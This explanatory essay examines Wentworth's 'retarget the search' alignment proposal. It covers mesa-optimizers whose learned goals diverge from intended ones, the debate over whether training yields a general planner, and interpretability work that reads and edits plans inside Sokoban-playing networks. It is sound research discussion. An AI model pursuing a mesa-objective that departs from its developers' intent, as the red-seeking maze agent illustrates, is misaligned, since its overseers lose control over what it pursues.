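# What the "retarget the search" alignment proposal assumes about learned world models

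## The proposal and the assumptions it makes

"Retarget the search" is a proposal for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made it in a short post of August 2022, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He starts from the possibility that a capable AI will contain a general planning process and, among its learned concepts, one that its developers would be glad for it to aim at, such as human values or the user's intention. If engineers could find both inside the system, they could connect them, and the planning process would then work towards the goal they had picked. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), retargeting the search is still the last step of what Wentworth calls his median plan, one typical route among many that he thinks possible.

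### Background

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers specify an objective function, which scores the network's performance, and a learning algorithm sets the weights by changing them in small steps that improve the score. The trained network turns each input into lists of numbers and transforms those lists repeatedly until it reaches an output. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, and *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) uses the word "representation" for all of them together. The weights are the same for every input, but the activations vary. An engineer can edit either to alter the network's behavior without retraining it.

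Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do. Those working on mechanistic interpretability look for the neurons, sub-networks or paths behind a behavior, while others study broad patterns of activation. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes one method of the second kind, representation engineering. Researchers present a model with material about a concept such as honesty, record the activations, and extract a direction in activation space that corresponds to the concept. Adding that direction to the activations, or subtracting it from them, changes how the model behaves.

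Interpretability researchers might find a world model and a planner inside an AI system. The world model is whatever in the system represents the state of its environment and how that state changes. The planner, which Wentworth calls "general-purpose search", is a process that takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that scores well on it. He uses "search" loosely, so the process doesn't have to list whole plans and test them one by one.

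Behavior alone does not show whether a network contains a planner. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it does no such search, so only the person who designed it is an optimizer. If a learning algorithm (the "base optimizer", with its "base objective") produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive fitness but produced human brains that pursue other things, as when people decide not to have children.

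The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective because no programmer wrote it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a toy case in which a learning algorithm trains an agent to reach doors in mazes, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score equally well in training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the door-seeker goes to a door, while the red-seeker navigates just as competently to a red object. Inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers wanted.

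### Three steps and two assumptions

Wentworth noticed that people who propose alignment schemes often describe something elaborate and then add that it would work much better with great interpretability tools. He argues that with such tools one could drop the elaborate part and align the AI directly. His procedure has three steps. First, engineers identify the AI's internal concept for the chosen alignment target, which might be human values, user intention, human mimicry or corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown from those responsible for the system). Second, they identify the AI's internal search process. Third, they "directly rewire/set the input state of" that process so that it targets the concept.

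The proposal rests on two stated assumptions. The first is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, so that the AI has an internal concept for at least one usable target. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), in which Wentworth restates the strategy, describes the hypothesis as the claim that a wide variety of minds in the same environment converge on basically the same concepts. The second is that Hubinger and colleagues are right about what training produces, so that the AI comes to contain a search process that is "general-purpose (i.e. retargetable)".

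Wentworth's third assumption, a large one, is that good enough interpretability tools will exist. In the 2023 restatement he considers a simple way of carrying out the plan, modelled on a technique for editing individual facts in a language model, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. He judges that the technique does not work all that robustly. The components it edits tend to mix several concepts. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* mentions "significant scaling and evaluation challenges" for sparse autoencoders, a more recent method for splitting activations into separate concepts. At the end of 2025, Wentworth's plan still began with getting to interpretability "that works and generalizes robustly". Even so, it is useful to assume the tools work and ask what training produces, since even excellent tools can locate a planner only in a system that has one.

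### The proposal as a formula

Hubinger and colleagues describe a planning network as one that predicts the outcomes of potential plans and searches for those with a desired outcome. Written out, such a network does this:

choose the plan *p* that maximizes *U*(*M*(*s*, *p*))

Here *s* is the current state, *p* is a candidate plan, and *M* is the world model, which predicts what will happen given a state and a plan. The objective *U* scores that prediction. The formula specifies which plan is correct but not how the planner finds it, since no real system could try every *p*.

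For the red-seeking agent, *s* is its position in the maze, *p* is a route, *M*(*s*, *p*) is the place where the route would end, and *U* is 1 if that place contains something red and 0 otherwise. To retarget the agent, engineers replace *U* with another function, *D*, which is 1 if the predicted end point is a door. They take the concept of a door that *M* already uses when it predicts what is where, rather than writing a definition from scratch. Everything else stays the same, and the agent walks to the blue door. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, describes the operation in programmers' terms. Engineers would locate whatever parts of the AI act as its utility function, then make the rest of the program call the user's values instead, expressed in the AI's own abstractions.

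The proposal takes the new objective from *M* because people mostly do not care about things that are easy to measure, such as sensor readings. Wentworth argues that our preferences are over trees, cars and other people, so the inputs to a person's utility function are latent variables in that person's world model, meaning quantities that the model infers and does not directly observe. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) argues that because values are functions of highly abstract variables, it is hard to point an AI at them until someone can read the AI's world model. Once someone can, it may be enough to find the target without also finding the search process, though the AI would still need a planner that responds when the target changes.

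### Three assumptions and two conditions

Wentworth's wording runs "general-purpose" and "retargetable" together, as if they were one property. They come apart once the formula is on the table, because a process that could serve many goals is one thing and a place where the current goal is stated is another. So his two assumptions contain three claims about the inside of the system, and the act of connecting the parts brings in two conditions more:

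1. There is a reusable planner. The maximization over *p* is a single process that works for many different objectives.
2. There is an objective slot, a part of the system that fixes what the planner aims at and that engineers can change while the planner and *M* stay as they are.
3. *M* contains a natural concept worth aiming at.
4. That concept has a form the planner can optimize.
5. The link between planner and concept lasts while the system goes on learning and acting.

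The maze agent shows why each of these assumptions is needed. Suppose training had given it only a habit of turning towards red. In the training mazes, nobody could tell it from an agent that plans, but it doesn't maximize anything, so it has no *U* to replace. The engineers could train a different habit into it, but that would be ordinary retraining.

Suppose next that the agent does plan, but saves time with learned guesses about which routes to consider, and the guesses all favor routes towards red things. If engineers change the stated objective from "red" to "door", the planner will still rarely consider a route to a blue door, because part of the old goal is in the guesses, outside the slot. A goal that training has built into weights, values or habits in this way, with no separate place that states it, is a compiled objective. Planners that call themselves on subproblems, such as first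 reaching a corridor and then the door, add a further complication, because they have a goal at every level. Wentworth explained in the comments under his post that he wants to change only the "outermost call", the top-level run whose goal all the subgoals serve. A system could take new subgoals freely and still have no slot for the top-level goal.

*M* might also lack the concept. If every door in training was red, the agent had no need to tell doors from red things, and *M* may hold only one concept where people have two. Wentworth expects that finding the target will be less like picking a concept from a list and more like writing it in the AI's "internal concept-language". The engineers might then assemble "door" from concepts of openings and passages, if the agent has those. On this reading, the proposal needs *M* to have concepts rich enough to express the target, which is a somewhat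 weaker requirement than having a single concept that matches it.

A learned concept may not have the right form to serve as *U*, which has to take a prediction and return a score. The maze agent might have a reliable door detector that responds to doors in view but not to doors at the end of imagined routes, in which case the planner would have nothing to maximize. Some of Wentworth's candidate targets raise the same difficulty. Corrigibility concerns how a system behaves towards its overseers throughout, so *M*(*s*, *p*) would have to predict the whole course of events, including the AI's own behavior, and *U* would have to score that. One commenter on the post favors setting the "value" of concepts in an AI's world model by hand, but lists exactly what value to give to exactly which concepts as an open problem.

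The score also has to be accurate for every plan the planner might pick. Wentworth's 2023 restatement shows that if the objective in the slot, *U′*, is within ε of the intended objective, *U*, for every outcome, the planner loses at most 2ε by using *U′*. Let *x* be the best outcome by *U′* and *y* the best by *U*. Then *U*(*x*) ≥ *U′*(*x*) − ε ≥ *U′*(*y*) − ε ≥ *U*(*y*) − 2ε. But if *U′* is close to *U* on ordinary outcomes and far off on some unusual ones, a strong planner may well find those unusual outcomes and prefer them. Sorting everyday cases correctly therefore doesn't show that a concept is accurate enough to use as the objective.

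Finally, the link must survive changes to *M* as the system learns. An ontology shift, a change in the set of concepts the system uses to describe the world, could leave the slot connected to something that no longer means what it did. Wentworth says that the target "may fall apart" if the AI cannot handle such shifts well, and he hopes that natural abstractions stay stable while the lower-level picture beneath them changes. The commenter quoted above pointed out that plans can cause the same problem, since an AI may consider innovative actions that would bring about situations the concept never had to cover.

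The same commenter noted that the strategy also applies where human programmers build the planner, as in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it. In that case the planner is known to exist, and an explicit value function is at least a candidate for the slot. The concept and the two conditions of fit remain as uncertain as before.

### What Wentworth claims and what he concedes

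Wentworth's main claim is that retargeting "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem", because the engineers set the internal objective directly. This is right under the definitions of Hubinger and colleagues, given the assumptions. The mesa-objective is a worry because it is whatever training happened to find, and it alone determines what the system does after training. If engineers write the objective themselves, it no longer matters what training found. Wentworth calls his proposal a "true reduction of the problem", whereas he thinks other schemes move the hard part from one black box to another.

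The reduction leaves one gap, between the objective in the slot and the goal that people intended. Wentworth classes this gap as an outer alignment problem and says it is unsolved. Two different errors seem to fall under it. The engineers may choose the wrong goal, or they may choose the right goal but connect the planner to the wrong concept. For instance, they might label a concept "user intention" when it actually represents what users will approve of. Wentworth can leave out the second error only because he assumes very good interpretability tools.

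He does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would mean "game over", and he would want a target that fails gracefully and has some tendency to keep the system correctable. He considers this limitation acceptable because the schemes his method would replace mostly concern moderately intelligent systems anyway. But he also wants the AI to be competent enough to handle ontology shifts, and he does not say whether any level of ability would be both low enough to be safe and high enough for that. He leaves it to experiment to determine which targets an AI's internal language can easily express, but guesses that user intention and human mimicry will be easier than human values. He acknowledges that either of his assumptions could fail, but adds that this would probably hurt rival schemes too and might mean the system is less dangerous.

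Wentworth also concedes that engineers would probably have to retarget repeatedly during training, starting when the search is only partly formed. Otherwise a misaligned AI might exist before they changed its goal. He lists this among details that seem "relatively straightforward", which looks optimistic. One open problem raised in the comments is that the planner may form before the system has learned the concepts its developers want it to pursue. During that part of training, engineers could change the goal but would have nothing suitable to change it to. The commenter tentatively suggests a good sandbox, which would keep the system contained until it has learned those concepts.

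## General-purpose search and why training might produce it

The proposal first assumes a reusable planner, which Wentworth's original post called "search" without defining the word. Many people who doubted the strategy had pictured a process that generates complete plans and discards the bad ones, which he thought was a poor description of how anyone plans. His follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), explains what he meant by search and why he expects training to produce it.

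### Defining the planner by its input and output

Wentworth defines general-purpose search only by its input, a goal from "a fairly broad range", and its output, a plan that scores well on that goal. An observer can test the process from outside by scoring the plan's consequences against the goal. The process must handle a broad range of problems in some realistic environment, but not every possible problem, which would be intractable. Problem-solving also involves gathering information, updating the world model and carrying out the plan, which are separate abilities.

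Generate-and-test, which Wentworth calls "babble and prune", meets this definition but scales very badly. On an empty 5 by 5 grid, a piece that moves one square up, down, left or right needs 8 moves to get from one corner to the opposite corner. Only 70 of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible eight-move sequences end there, so a random guess succeeds about once in 936 tries. On a 10 by 10 grid, the trip takes 18 moves and a random guess succeeds about once in 1.4 million tries.

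People can plan without listing every option. Wentworth describes someone planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores, so the choice of store can wait, but the shopper's calendar is tight, so they look for a free time first. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favors a time near the end of the day. The shopper then picks a store close to the previous appointment. Choosing the time first eliminates most possible trips at once.

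Leon Lang, commenting on Wentworth's post, suspected that guessing is still needed at a lower level, since even a computer that shows only the open stores has to go through a database to find them. Wentworth replied that guessing works well enough on small problems, and that most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones.

Oliver Sourbut objected in the same thread that the definition is too broad. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, uses one matrix formula to find the line with the smallest total squared error for any set of points. The formula takes in a problem and returns the best answer without comparing alternatives. Sourbut would reserve "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals. He considers the formula a very good heuristic, which a person might retrieve, judge suitable and apply. In his view, someone with good enough heuristics can search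 properly while considering only one proposal.

Sourbut allowed that requiring "a fairly broad range" of goals might already exclude least squares, and for retargeting, the requirement must exclude it. The least-squares formula accepts any data but has only one goal, so someone who wants to minimize the largest single error needs another method. Whether a process weighs proposals matters less for retargeting. If a process took in many different goals and computed a good plan for each in one step, engineers could still retarget it, whether or not Sourbut would call it search.

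### A* and heuristics from relaxed problems

Another commenter suggested the name "general-purpose planning". Wentworth kept "search" because he wanted readers to think of algorithms such as A* (pronounced "A-star"), which finds the cheapest route between two points in a network. A* extends routes outward from the start, one step at a time, and always continues the route with the lowest value of

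*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *n* is the point the route has reached, *g*(*n*) is the cost so far, and *h*(*n*) is a heuristic, an easily computed estimate of the remaining cost that guides which options to try first. A* spreads out in all directions if *h* is zero everywhere and heads almost straight for the goal if *h* is accurate. If *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete route that A* selects has the lowest possible cost, because every unfinished route by then has an *f* at least as high, and its total cost when finished cannot be lower than its *f*.

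In A*, only the goal test and the heuristic *h* depend on the destination. Engineers can change the goal test quickly, so how easily they can retarget the search depends on where *h* comes from.

One source of search heuristics is problem relaxation, in which the planner drops some constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution to guide its search on the full problem. The best solution to the relaxed problem is always at least as good as the best solution to the full one, because every plan that works under all the constraints also works when some are removed.

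In a maze, the planner can estimate the distance to a goal by ignoring the walls. In the 5 by 5 grid, with squares numbered by column and row, the start is (0,0), goal A is (4,4) and goal B is (0,4). A wall fills row 2 except for a gap at (4,2). Without the wall, the distance from any square (*x*, *y*) to a goal (*a*, *b*) is |*x* − *a*| + |*y* − *b*|. From the start, that is 8 for A and 4 for B. The same rule gives the planner a heuristic for any goal square.

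Suppose instead that a system has learned a table of the true distance from each square to A. The table is perfect for reaching A, but it doesn't list distances to B.

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| True distance from the start | 8 | 12 |
| Estimate from the start, wall ignored | 8 | 4 |
| Value at the start in the learned table for A | 8 | 8 |
| Value at the goal square in the learned table for A | 0 | 4 |

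The wall-free estimate for B is poor because the real route has to go right to reach the gap and then come back. A* will examine all eight squares in the first four columns in front of the wall before it tries the last column, but it still finds the shortest route. If the planner used the table for A instead, it would favor squares near A, and it might not find the shortest route because the table overestimates distances near B. The system would have to learn a second table for B. A table covering every pair of open squares would hold 21 × 21 = 441 numbers, while the rule takes a single line.

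The table is a small compiled objective because the goal is built into its numbers, whereas the relaxation rule takes the goal as an input. Lang drew the same distinction between a heuristic, which takes a problem and returns a solution or an easier problem, and a heuristic generator, which takes a problem and returns a heuristic.

Programmers have built such generators for a long time. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes a planner that makes its own heuristic for any task written as a set of actions, a starting state and a list of goals. Each action has preconditions, facts it makes true and facts it makes false (its "delete list"). FF ignores the delete lists, so once a fact is true, it stays true. In the maze, a piece that moved to a new square would also still be on the old one. FF then finds a plan for this easier task and uses the number of actions in it as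 the heuristic.

In a small example, two goals are each one action away once a shared preparatory step is done, so reaching both takes three actions. An earlier planner, HSP, estimated two steps for each goal separately and added them to get four. FF extracts a relaxed plan, counts the shared step once and gets three. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is computationally hard, so FF uses one it can find quickly, which means its estimate can be too high. FF outperformed every other fully automatic system at a planning competition in 2000. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) reports that 7 of the 11 domain-independent planners at the 2002 competition estimated distances from relaxed plans.

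General heuristic generators therefore exist, and they work for goals that their programmers never saw. But planning is intractable in the general case, and Hoffmann and Nebel attribute FF's success to a simple structure that almost all the benchmark tasks share. They also acknowledge that they developed FF on some of those benchmarks. Lang pointed out that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction unless one already has some sense of which constraints to drop. FF's designers chose those constraints by hand, whereas a trained network would have to learn which ones to drop.

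### Compact solutions

Wentworth first argues that people have a general ability to find plans, then gives reasons why training might produce the same ability in a network. He lists things that a colleague had to do at work over a couple of years, including building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settling neighbors' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The colleague did most of these only once and did them decently. Wentworth concludes that the colleague can't have learned a separate set of heuristics for each task, so he must have a more general ability.

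Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, started from the opposite expectation in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He regards retargetable search as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he gives it a low prior probability because people know little about how intelligence works. He finds the arguments for it too weak to raise that probability much.

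The oldest argument, from Hubinger and colleagues, is that learning algorithms tend to find simple solutions, and that a planner is a simple way to store complicated behavior. A procedure for solving any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. A learning process that strongly preferred short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it trained on a single maze. Wentworth adds a reason to expect this preference. A solution that needs fewer of a network's weights leaves the rest free to take any value, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to reach one of them.

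Ivan Vendrov had already disputed this argument in *inner search processes are not compute efficient* (2022). A program with a short description can take extremely long to run. Perhaps the shortest program for sorting a list is one that shuffles it at random until it happens to be in order. Human programmers prefer short programs because their own time is expensive, but a network in training is limited to a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. If the network uses some of that computation for search, it has less left for computing a better direct response. He thinks training may well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

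Vendrov also doubted that training favors short programs. The usual explanation is that networks generalize because training keeps their weights small, which is a different kind of simplicity. If most weights were free to vary, engineers should also be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but Vendrov put the practical limit in 2022 at about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied under Wentworth's post that the freedom may lie in combinations of weights, in which case there would be no individual weights to delete. His mathematics suggested that training favors networks with fewer independent features, a measure of complexity that resembles description length, but he had not fully worked out the connection.

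Vendrov's objection holds against the argument in its original form. Training seems to favor some kind of simplicity, but nobody in the exchange showed that planners are simple in that sense. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expected that a penalty on running time would discourage planners. They also noted that training improves a network in small steps, so a planner would need to be useful even when only partly built.

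The objection weakens the human example too. Evolution had to specify the brain through a limited amount of DNA, which Vendrov sees as strong pressure towards short descriptions. Gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights) has no such limit at present. He allowed for an exception in domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes. Heuristics have no shortcuts to exploit there, so search takes little extra computation, and a preference for simplicity could lead training to produce it.

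A network can also be part planner and part heuristics. In *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, a comment thread under his post, Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree, with a program that enumerates actions and evaluates their consequences at one end and a thermostat at the other. He claims only that gradient descent does little to push programs towards the search end.

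### Varied tasks and new situations

A system that trains on many kinds of problem has to be general in some way to do well, and Wentworth expects it to get there with a few general parts rather than many special ones. Hubinger and colleagues modeled this with a simple formula. They measured optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of possible policies. Training supplies *P* bits in total and has to prepare the network for *N* different situations. The network can also do *x* bits of optimization for itself in each situation, but producing a network with that ability costs training *f*(*x*) bits. Each situation then gets

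(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose that *P* is 1,000 bits and that a planner uses up 500 of them but adds 20 bits in every situation. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without the planner and 50 + 20 = 70 with it, so the planner makes the result worse. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without the planner and 5 + 20 = 25 with it. The planner improves the result once the number of situations, *N*, exceeds 500/20 = 25, because the bits from training are divided among the situations, while the planner adds its full 20 bits in each.

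The model's weak point is its assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy, one of several simplifications that Hubinger and colleagues call questionable. Real situations overlap, so a single heuristic can help in a thousand of them. The effective *N* may therefore be much smaller than the number of situations, and the planner's advantage may never make up for the optimization needed to find it.

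Thane Ruthenis offered a more direct argument in a comment that Wentworth called "very good and important". Agents in the real world often face new circumstances, so they can't have memorized a good response. If failure is fatal, selection favors agents that can work out what to do. Ruthenis adds that machine learning already applies some of this pressure because it mostly doesn't repeat training examples. Selecting for the ability to cope with entirely new environments would apply more.

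This argument rules out memorization, but a learned rule can also work in situations that are new to it. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write 25 Python heuristics for each planning domain and kept the one that solved the most training tasks. In the block-stacking domain, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. The selected heuristic, written by DeepSeek R1, solved 66 of the 90 test tasks, though it was useless outside that domain. This kind of novelty favors rules that generalize within a domain. A general planner would be necessary only if the new situations differed in kind, like those in the colleague's job.

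### Planners that call themselves

To find a road route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. These are search problems too, so the same process can solve them if it accepts a different destination. Wentworth considers this the main reason to expect a retargetable planner rather than one with a fixed goal. Breaking problems into subproblems is useful nearly everywhere, and a single process that accepts many goals takes up less of a network than a separate process for each goal.

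Vendrov replied that this works only in recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly on their own results. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, passes its input through a fixed series of layers. A planner in one group of layers couldn't call itself, so the network would need another copy for each level of subproblem, and the saving would disappear.

The objection holds for a single pass through the network, but a language model runs the same weights again for each piece of text it produces, with everything written so far as input. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer make heavy use of this loop. A planner could use the same weights to solve one subproblem in one stretch of reasoning and the next subproblem in another. This doesn't show that such a planner exists, but it means the architecture doesn't rule out the benefit that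 Wentworth described. Vendrov came much closer to Wentworth's view after reading the post, whose argument about general heuristic generators made him expect algorithms like A* inside trained systems "despite their computational overhead".

### Whether good heuristics serve more than one goal

Shah's other objection, which does not depend on compactness, is that a model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then its success depends mostly on how it chooses which plans to generate, and changing the goal would not change that choice. Wentworth first answered that A* does not enumerate plans blindly. Shah replied that this only moves the problem to the heuristic. He thought A* heuristics depend heavily on the setting and the goal, and that more powerful systems would need even more specialized ones.

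Wentworth answers that heuristics depend on the environment but mostly not on the goal. If a person's time is scarce, finding a free slot first is a good way to plan a meeting, a vacation or a workout. In road-trip planning, straight-line distance is a useful heuristic for almost any pair of cities. He gives two reasons. First, an environment has stable constraints, such as physical laws, human laws and limited money, and the same few constraints usually bind whatever the goal is. Second, distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities, so plans for many goals will have to work through those quantities. Stored solutions to common subproblems would also help with many goals.

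The planning experiments provide evidence for both sides of this dispute. Corrêa and colleagues tested their heuristics on 720 tasks from eight domains. In the same Python planner, search without any heuristic solved 120 tasks, FF's general heuristic solved 243, and the domain-specific heuristics written by DeepSeek R1 solved 373. The best general heuristic in an optimized C++ planner solved 324, so faster software narrows the gap. Specialization helps, as Shah expected, but each of these heuristics is specialized to a whole domain and works for every task in it.

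How far that supports Wentworth depends on the domain. The heuristic for stacking blocks checks which of the blocks named in the goal are out of place and counts the blocks on top of them, so it can give new estimates at once if someone requests a different arrangement. In another domain, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners and tightens nuts. The heuristic there assigns the nearest available spanner to each loose nut. It solved 70 of 90 tasks, compared with 30 for FF's heuristic, but it would not help with a goal unrelated to nuts. So the claim that a heuristic "depends on the environment, not the goal" seems right for new goals of the same type as the old ones but doubtful for others.

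General heuristics are also still improving. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, had language models repeatedly rewrite heuristic programs and kept the ones that solved more tasks faster. Their best general heuristic solved more tasks in unseen domains than the strongest human-designed one. For plans that must be optimal, *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) reports that the strongest heuristics are still domain-independent, although its method for learning specialized ones looks promising. In all this work people wrote the search algorithm, so the results show which heuristics are useful to a planner, not which ones gradient descent would find.

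The chess engine Stockfish is the standard example of a planner whose heuristics don't transfer to new goals. One commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* described it as retargetable search sped up by very specialized heuristics for winning. If engineers changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, it could still generate legal moves and look ahead, but its estimates of who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would take "an entirely parallel learning process". He also argued that such heuristics multiply a system's speed rather than add to it, so a general algorithm that lacks them can't compete.

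Other commenters replied that such specialized systems would not be general AI, and that general AI is the main source of the danger. They argued that if a system can handle tasks far from its training, its methods must also work for new goals. The first commenter answered that generality can be very uneven. Humans can pursue almost any goal, but they are far better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and they build specialized tools for what they do badly. He expected a general AI to do the same, and to be much better at the goals it trained on than at "human values". One of his opponents accepted that a retargeted system would be less efficient, but expected too little competition for this to matter, because engineers could retarget all the relevant AIs. The first commenter thought the efficiency gap could be very large, and that it would matter even with moderate competition.

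The reply about generality addresses the Stockfish objection's claim that there would be no general planner to find, but not its claim that the planner would be worse at its new goal. How much worse would depend on how similar the new goal is to the goals that shaped the planner's heuristics, and nobody in the thread had evidence on this for human values or user intention.

Shah's objection about generating plans still applies in a narrower form. He described two systems that might both count as containing A*. The first is entirely A*, with a single goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with heuristics for that goal. In the second, A* is a subroutine that the rest of the system calls with various subgoals. Wentworth had roughly the second in mind, with heuristics that the subroutine generates itself or takes from a general library. Shah accepted this as a plausible design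 once Wentworth explained that the planner calls itself and that engineers would change the goal of only the outermost call. But Shah still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role. He doubted that one could easily retarget even an adult human. Wentworth thought one could, although he said that most people "mostly just operate out of cache" and that a retargeted person would be quite unlike a normal one.

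Nathan Helm-Burger, commenting on Wentworth's post, suggested testing whether an agent can produce new heuristics for new tasks or only reuses a few existing ones. In the maze, the test would be to move the goal from A to B without further training. An agent that derives its estimates from the layout and the goal would look for B immediately, while one that had learned the table for A would keep favoring squares near A. B has to be a goal that was absent from training, because an agent that had learned a separate table for each training goal would also pass if B were one of them. Researchers have also looked for planning inside networks trained on Sokoban and chess.

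## Planning found inside game-playing networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. AI researchers have long used the game to test planning, and it has provided the best evidence so far that training can produce a planner in a network that wasn't designed with one.

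### A network with no built-in planner

In these experiments the board is 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets arranged differently in each level. The network receives the board as input and chooses a direction to move. Its reward is +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for each step. The training is "model-free", meaning that programmers supply neither a model of the game nor a procedure for looking ahead. The game-playing program MuZero also learns from reward, but it plans with a search algorithm that people wrote.

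The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory is laid out like the board, and each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so each channel is a map of the level. A layer updates a square mainly from the numbers at that square and its eight neighbors, using the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move.

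Guez and colleagues noticed that these networks solve more levels if they have to stand still for a while before they start. In the network that Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues analyzed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), six idle steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. A planner would benefit from extra time, but so might a complicated set of learned rules, and the only way to distinguish the two is to examine the inside of the network.

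### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call a network a planner if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that a network with a board-shaped memory would store its plan as a map, so they looked for two facts about each square: which way the next box to leave the square will go, and from which direction the player will next step onto it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

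They looked for these facts with linear probes. A probe takes the 32 numbers at a square, computes one weighted sum for each of the five values, and picks the value with the highest sum. With only 160 weights, it can do little planning of its own. As a check, they trained other probes on the raw board instead of the network's memory. They tested all the probes on 1,000 games in new levels and scored them by F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with both misses and false alarms. In the second layer, the probes on the network's memory scored 0.91 to 0.93 on the four directions for boxes and 0.82 to 0.83 for the player. Probes on the raw board scored between 0 and 0.31.

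The network does not seem to store its plan as a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Probes with 64 times as many weights predicted its next ten moves only a little better than probes on the raw board did.

Bush and colleagues then read out the map after each run through the layers and watched it fill in. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the first route was short but would have blocked the player's way, and a longer one soon replaced it. When the researchers put a wall across a planned route during the game, the map changed to a route around it. When they removed a wall, the map sometimes, but not always, changed to the new shortcut. The map even showed routes from boxes to targets in levels with no player.

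These handmade examples illustrate the process without measuring it, but one set of levels does provide a measurement. In each, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target at once seals the corridor and loses the level. The network needed no idle steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. One would expect this if the network has to build a route back from the far end before that route can affect its first move.

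The remaining condition is that the network acts on its plans. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along either. Without edits, the network chose the short path. They then edited the network's memory during play, adding the probe's weights for "never" at the squares of the short path and, at the start of the long path, the weights for the direction that leads along it. Depending on the layer edited, the player took the long path in 90% to 99% of its levels and the box took it in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 4% to 34%. The stored plan therefore helps to cause the behavior, although these edits changed only the route and not the destination.

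### How a plan grows

Taufeeque and colleagues were able to read the plans of a separately trained DRC network without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 of them as path channels, which mark future movements. If the value in a "right" channel is high at some square, a box on that square will go right. They could not interpret 21 of the other 37 channels, and the rest mark such things as the next move or the positions of targets.

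To test this division, they erased what chosen channels remembered from earlier steps but let them recompute their values from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the network's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the long-term plan is therefore in the path channels, though the 10.5% drop means that the other channels also contribute.

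Suppose a box's target is below it and to the right, with open floor between, so the box could go down then right, or right then down. First, the kernels that process the board image place positive values beside the box and beside the target. On the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels both become active. On the square to the left of the target, the "right" channel becomes active, since a box pushed right from there would reach the target.

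Plan extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. In the "right" channel, one kernel spreads a positive value to the next square on the right, extending the route forward from the box. Another spreads it to the left, extending the route backward from the target. Turn kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's. They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so a route usually turns only where it cannot continue straight. A kernel extends a route by one square each time the network applies it, but the network has several layers and runs them repeatedly, so a route can grow by several squares before each move.

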